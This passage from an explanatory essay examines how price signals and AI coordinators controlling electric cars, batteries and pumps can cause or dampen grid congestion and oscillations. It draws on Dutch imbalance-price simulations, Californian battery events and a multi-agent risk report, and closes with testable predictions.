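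When the country has a large electricity surplus, the imbalance price can be negative, so a company earns money by charging more than it planned. At −200 euros per megawatt-hour, it earns 200 euros for each extra megawatt-hour. All the companies see the same price and charge at the same time, which reduces the national surplus but overloads the local line. With prices from July 2023 to June 2024, this happened in 344 quarter-hours (86 hours), spread over 94 days.

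Nguyen and colleagues propose a second signal. The local grid operator forecasts the load for the next two quarter-hours and warns companies in any area where it expects congestion. There, the usual reward for helping the national balance no longer applies. They tested two versions:

- **Two-price:** a company that departs from its schedule in the helpful direction gets or pays only the day-ahead price, so extra charging costs as much as it would have the day before.
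- **Dual-price:** a company that uses more than planned always pays the price for raising generation, and one that uses less always receives the price for lowering it, whatever the country needs.

Both versions removed every overload in a three-day example. Over the whole year, the dual-price version reduced the overloaded quarter-hours only from 344 to 292 (15.1 percent), and the two-price version reduced them by 11.9 percent. One likely reason is that the alternative prices can still make extra charging attractive. For example, when the country has a surplus, the price for raising generation is often zero, so the extra electricity is free under the dual-price version.

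The change reduced the companies' yearly profit only slightly, by 1.8 to 1.9 percent when the new prices applied just in the congested area and by about twice as much when they applied everywhere during congestion. But companies would have to submit separate schedules for each area, and smaller groups of customers are harder to forecast. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that it may seem unfair to pay companies differently depending on where their customers live.

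The simulated cars do not affect the national price, so the study shows a conflict between two networks but cannot show an oscillation. It also assumes that companies know exactly when their customers will drive and whether the country is short of power. Real companies are less certain and may react more cautiously, especially now that TenneT publishes its data later. The 86-hour figure could therefore be too high for this grid, and other grids may have more or less spare capacity.

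Whatever its formula, a single price can signal all devices to consume more or less, but it cannot signal more consumption on one street and less on another. A coordinator of several infrastructures therefore needs at least a separate signal for each place or network whose limit matters.

### What changes when the coordinator gives commands

Suppose the country has a surplus of 100 MW and two areas have enough electric cars with flexible charging times to absorb it. The line to the first area has 10 MW to spare, and the line to the second has 90 MW. If both areas react equally to a national price, each takes 50 MW and the first line is overloaded by 40 MW. A coordinator that controls the cars can send 10 MW to the first area and 90 MW to the second.

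An AI coordinator avoids herding because it accounts for all the other cars when it sets each car's command. In June, Kraken (2026) and the equipment maker Schneider Electric announced that they would combine live data on local grid limits with control of cars, batteries and industrial loads. A coordinator would need such live grid data in this example, though the announcement contains no measured results.

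Relying on one AI coordinator also makes errors add up. Suppose 100,000 batteries each deliver 5 kW, or 500 MW in total. If each battery independently misjudges its own output by about 1 kW, most of the errors cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by about 0.3 MW. If the coordinator's model misjudges every battery by 1 kW in the same direction, the total is wrong by 100 MW, more than 300 times as much.

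The coordinator can correct an error in its model of the cars by measuring the grid again, but it needs a second, independent measurement to correct an error in the meter. Suppose the grid has a surplus of 100 MW and the cars draw 20 percent more than the model predicts. They absorb 120 MW and leave a shortage of 20 MW. The next measurement shows this shortage, and the next command reduces the deviation to 4 MW. If the cars instead respond as predicted but the meter reads 30 MW too high, they absorb 130 MW and leave a shortage of 30 MW. The meter then shows a balanced grid, so the coordinator makes no correction.

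A faulty instruction can also spread faster than anyone can check it, as the blank fields in Google's cloud did in 2025. Kraken's 8 GW fleet is more than twice the sudden 3 GW loss that the European grid's reserves can cover. A single mistake is unlikely to cause a loss that large there, because the fleet includes many kinds of equipment and Kraken's customers range from Octopus Energy in Britain to Tokyo Gas. But the fleet is still growing fast and could eventually reach that size on one grid.

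Central commands also prevent herding only within one coordinator's fleet. If two coordinators see the same 100 MW shortage and each supply 100 MW, they create a 100 MW surplus. If both then correct that surplus in full, the shortage returns. Together they act like the adjustable fleet in the first section with a *k* of 2, and a third coordinator would make the deviation double in every round. To avoid this, each coordinator would have to correct only its share, which requires knowing who else is responding.

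In California, several organizations already call on the same companies' batteries. On 9 September 2026 the batteries discharged 580 MW in response to both a high price in a state programme and a request from the utility PG&E (Bonner, 2026, *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave*). The next evening another utility made a separate request and received more than 140 MW. All of these organizations wanted more power, so their requests didn't conflict. A coordinator that serves both a national grid and a local one, or both power and water, will sometimes have to decide which comes first.

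### Copies of one model in separate control rooms

Ten utilities could also buy the same AI model and run it separately. Their mistakes could then coincide even without a common price or command linking them. Suppose each copy forecasts its utility's demand with a typical error of 50 MW, and the utilities share 500 MW of reserves. The table shows how the correlation between the errors affects their total, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

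| Correlation between errors | Typical joint error (MW) | Hours per year above the reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 218 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 371 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 500 | 2,800 |

Each controller's accuracy is the same in every row, so no utility could detect the difference from its own records. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the reserves run out 14 times as often as with no correlation. A better model could still be worth having. If it cut each controller's error from 50 to 25 MW, the joint error would be 185 MW even with a correlation of 0.5, not far above the 158 MW of ten independent but less accurate controllers.

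Copies of one AI coordinator can overreact as well as misjudge. If each copy detects the same shortage on a shared grid and tries to correct all of it, they behave like coordinators that have no information about one another. In principle, a copy could correct only a tenth of the shortage if it had information that nine others had received the same data, had power available and were going to act.

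Utilities are beginning to get the tools for this arrangement. In June 2026, Kraken announced a way for its clients to connect outside AI agents to its data and processes (Kraken, 2026). If many clients connected agents built on the same model, those agents would have similar response rules and some of the same data.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the 2010 flash crash to explain how agents with similar strategies can destabilize a market by reacting to a common signal. Hammond and colleagues expect the problem to become much worse if a handful of leading models make the decisions for many agents that appear to be different. Those agents would share weaknesses and biases, partly because even competing models learn from much of the same data.

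Hammond and colleagues also point out that a system can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm in a network. The chargers and pumps are a small example. The researchers recommend testing and monitoring whole networks of agents, using a variety of models, and introducing new versions gradually. For critical systems, they suggest that regulators could require pauses when behaviour passes certain limits, a return to an earlier strategy, or restrictions on how many agents interact. They also raise the possibility of rules against updating all models at the same time.

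Staggered updates are probably the cheapest of these measures to implement. If an operator with 8 GW first sends a new version to a tenth of its devices, a serious error affects 0.8 GW, which most large grids can absorb. But an urgent repair also takes longer to reach every device.

There is less evidence for the warnings about power grids than for those about finance. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on unstable groups of agents has used small, abstract games and simple AI systems. They also know of no case in which today's leading AI systems have shown the chaotic behaviour seen in some of those games. They make a good case for testing but do not estimate how likely such failures are.

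### Why a capable coordinator might calm the swings

Almost every oscillation in electricity markets described so far comes from missing information about how others will respond. A coordinator that controls all the devices has this information or can learn it. It can measure how each network responds, include that response in its plan, and revise the plan when measurements differ from what it predicted. In the feeder study, a central plan designed to minimize the peak created no new peak in winter.

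A single AI coordinator could also use one infrastructure to help another. When cars need to charge quickly, it could delay water pumping for half an hour if the tanks are full enough. Separate operators would have to learn this through a price, with the timing problems that prices bring.

In the Californian test of July 2025, the home batteries visibly reduced the demand that other power plants had to meet, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Tesla, Sunrun hail 'win-win for the household and the grid'* (2025). This is good evidence that a coordinator can get large numbers of devices to deliver power on request. It is weaker evidence about feedback, because the batteries only had to discharge during a two-hour period set in advance and did not have to keep correcting a deviation that they were also causing.

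The argument is strong for everyday swings. A rough estimate of the networks' response was enough to stop the oscillation between the chargers and the pumps, and an AI system that learns from constant measurements should estimate that response more accurately.

Rare failures are the harder problem. Suppose ten independent coordinators each control 800 MW, and each loses its whole fleet once in ten years. The grid then loses 800 MW about once a year, which its reserves can cover. If one coordinator controls all 8 GW and fails just as rarely, the average loss per year is the same, but the grid loses all 8 GW at once, about once a decade. A single coordinator ten times as reliable would still cause a loss about once a century that the reserves could not cover.

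A grid could get much of the benefit without the full risk if devices kept some independent protection. For example, each charger could refuse commands that change its power too fast, or reduce its load when it measures a low frequency itself. These local rules would need to differ slightly between devices, or the devices would all share a new threshold like the one at 50.2 Hz.

### Predictions that researchers could test

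**Gains should add up across networks.** An operator can test this without causing swings by changing the price by a small random amount in some intervals and measuring how much each network responds. The sum of the responses should predict how quickly disturbances fade when all the networks are connected. With a gain of 0.6, a deviation of 10 MW falls below 1 MW in 5 intervals. If a second network adds 0.3, this should take 22 intervals. Slower recovery would therefore be a warning long before the joint gain reaches one. If recovery hardly slows, the networks are already anticipating one another or responding at different times, so their effects don't fully add up.

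**A commanded fleet's percentage error should stop shrinking as the fleet grows.** If devices' errors are independent, a fleet of 100,000 should have a tenth of the percentage error of a fleet of 1,000, but an error in the model they share would not shrink. Tesla and Kraken could check this with past events by comparing promised and delivered power for random groups of different sizes. They could also split a fleet into two random halves and see whether both tend to deliver too much or too little on the same days.

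Copies of one model should share more errors than different models do. Researchers could test this by running ten simulated utilities on the same model and then on ten different ones, while separately varying whether the utilities receive the same data. The prediction could well fail, because Ross and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixing companies' models in their trading scenarios. If the same is true of grid control, giving controllers independent data would help more than using different models.

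Strongly negative Dutch prices should raise the load most at substations with many flexible cars and batteries. Grid operators already have the measurements to test this. Comparing these substations with ones that have few such devices, at the same moments, would separate the effect of the price from the effects of weather and time of day. If there is no difference, the peaks operators have recorded probably have another cause, such as the reserves TenneT activates itself.

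**California's 200-dollar trigger should eventually affect the price it depends on.** The programme uses the day-ahead price, so the batteries cannot switch on and off every few minutes as they do on the island. But suppose tomorrow evening's price would be 210 dollars without the batteries and 190 with them. If traders expect the batteries to discharge, the price is 190 dollars and the batteries stay idle. If traders expect them to stay idle, the price is 210 dollars and they discharge. Either way the traders are wrong, as at the El Farol bar. With a large enough fleet, prices on evenings when supply is tight should cluster around 200 dollars or jump above and below it from one day to the next. The current fleet may be too small to produce a visible effect, but the market publishes its prices, so anyone can check as the fleet grows.
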